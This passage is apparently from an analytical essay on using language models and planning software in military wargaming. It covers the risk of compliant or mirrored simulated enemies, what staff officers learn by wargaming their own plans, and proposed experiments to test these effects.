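The danger of an agreeable simulated enemy has the most direct evidence. In Huang and colleagues' simulator, attackers did worse against an enemy that reacted than against one that followed fixed rules. A staff that tested its plans only against the fixed-rule enemy would have thought them safer than they were. The result comes from one simulator, but it matches what happened when people scripted the enemy in Millennium Challenge.

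A language model can be a compliant opponent even if nobody scripts its moves. The players in League and Dawson's first two games had no set goals and kept finding ways to avoid a war. If the enemy did that in a test of the river crossing, the garrison might withdraw and the plan would look excellent. Telling the enemy commander to hold the river whatever the losses might make the same plan fail. The officer who writes those instructions strongly influences whether the plan passes, so he should not have helped draft the plan.

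Using the same tools for both sides also risks mirroring, because a model that has learned mostly from American doctrine may play a foreign commander as an American officer with different equipment. This is only an argument so far. Losey reports that Niewood is aware of the risk, and that the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI in war.

Researchers could test how realistic the software is by repeating Kesten Green's role-play experiments with it, and could run hundreds of disputes instead of eight. The disputes would need to have ended after the model was trained, because otherwise their outcomes might be in its training data. Until someone does this, a staff should treat a simulated enemy's moves, like those of a single human player, only as suggestions about what could happen.

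### What the officers learn

Staff officers also learn their own plan by wargaming it. An operations officer who has played through a river crossing knows why there are extra shells beside the guns and why the drone has to stay over the road. If the drone crashes, she knows what information she must get another way. If software had given her the same plan, she would see only a table row assigning the drone to watch a road.

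This concern rests on argument and experience, because nobody seems to have measured what a staff loses when it does not play through its own plan. The battalion at the National Training Center that wargamed only its final assault was badly prepared for the approach, but its plan had also missed a danger there, so it is unclear whether poor understanding or a poor plan was to blame. The Army's laboratory treats the question as open and will next study how generative AI changes planning staffs' responsibilities and which mental skills planners will need most.

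Planning software should be compared with what staffs do now. Most American divisions in large exercises already skip the wargame, so software would not take it away from them. It could make a wargame possible by drafting the COAs early enough to leave time for one, or by playing the enemy when no officer is free. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH experiment, told Henley that the software's plans were "a good foundation". Staff who improve a draft themselves may come to understand it well, but those who are short of time may simply approve it.

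A military college could test this by giving teams of students the same software-drafted plan. Half the teams would wargame it for two hours against a human opponent, and the other half would spend two hours reading it and the software's analysis. In the exercise that followed, instructors would destroy a bridge or move the enemy reserve early, then record how long each team took to notice and whether its new orders made sense. Because both groups would start from the same plan, a difference between them would show what the students had learned from wargaming it.
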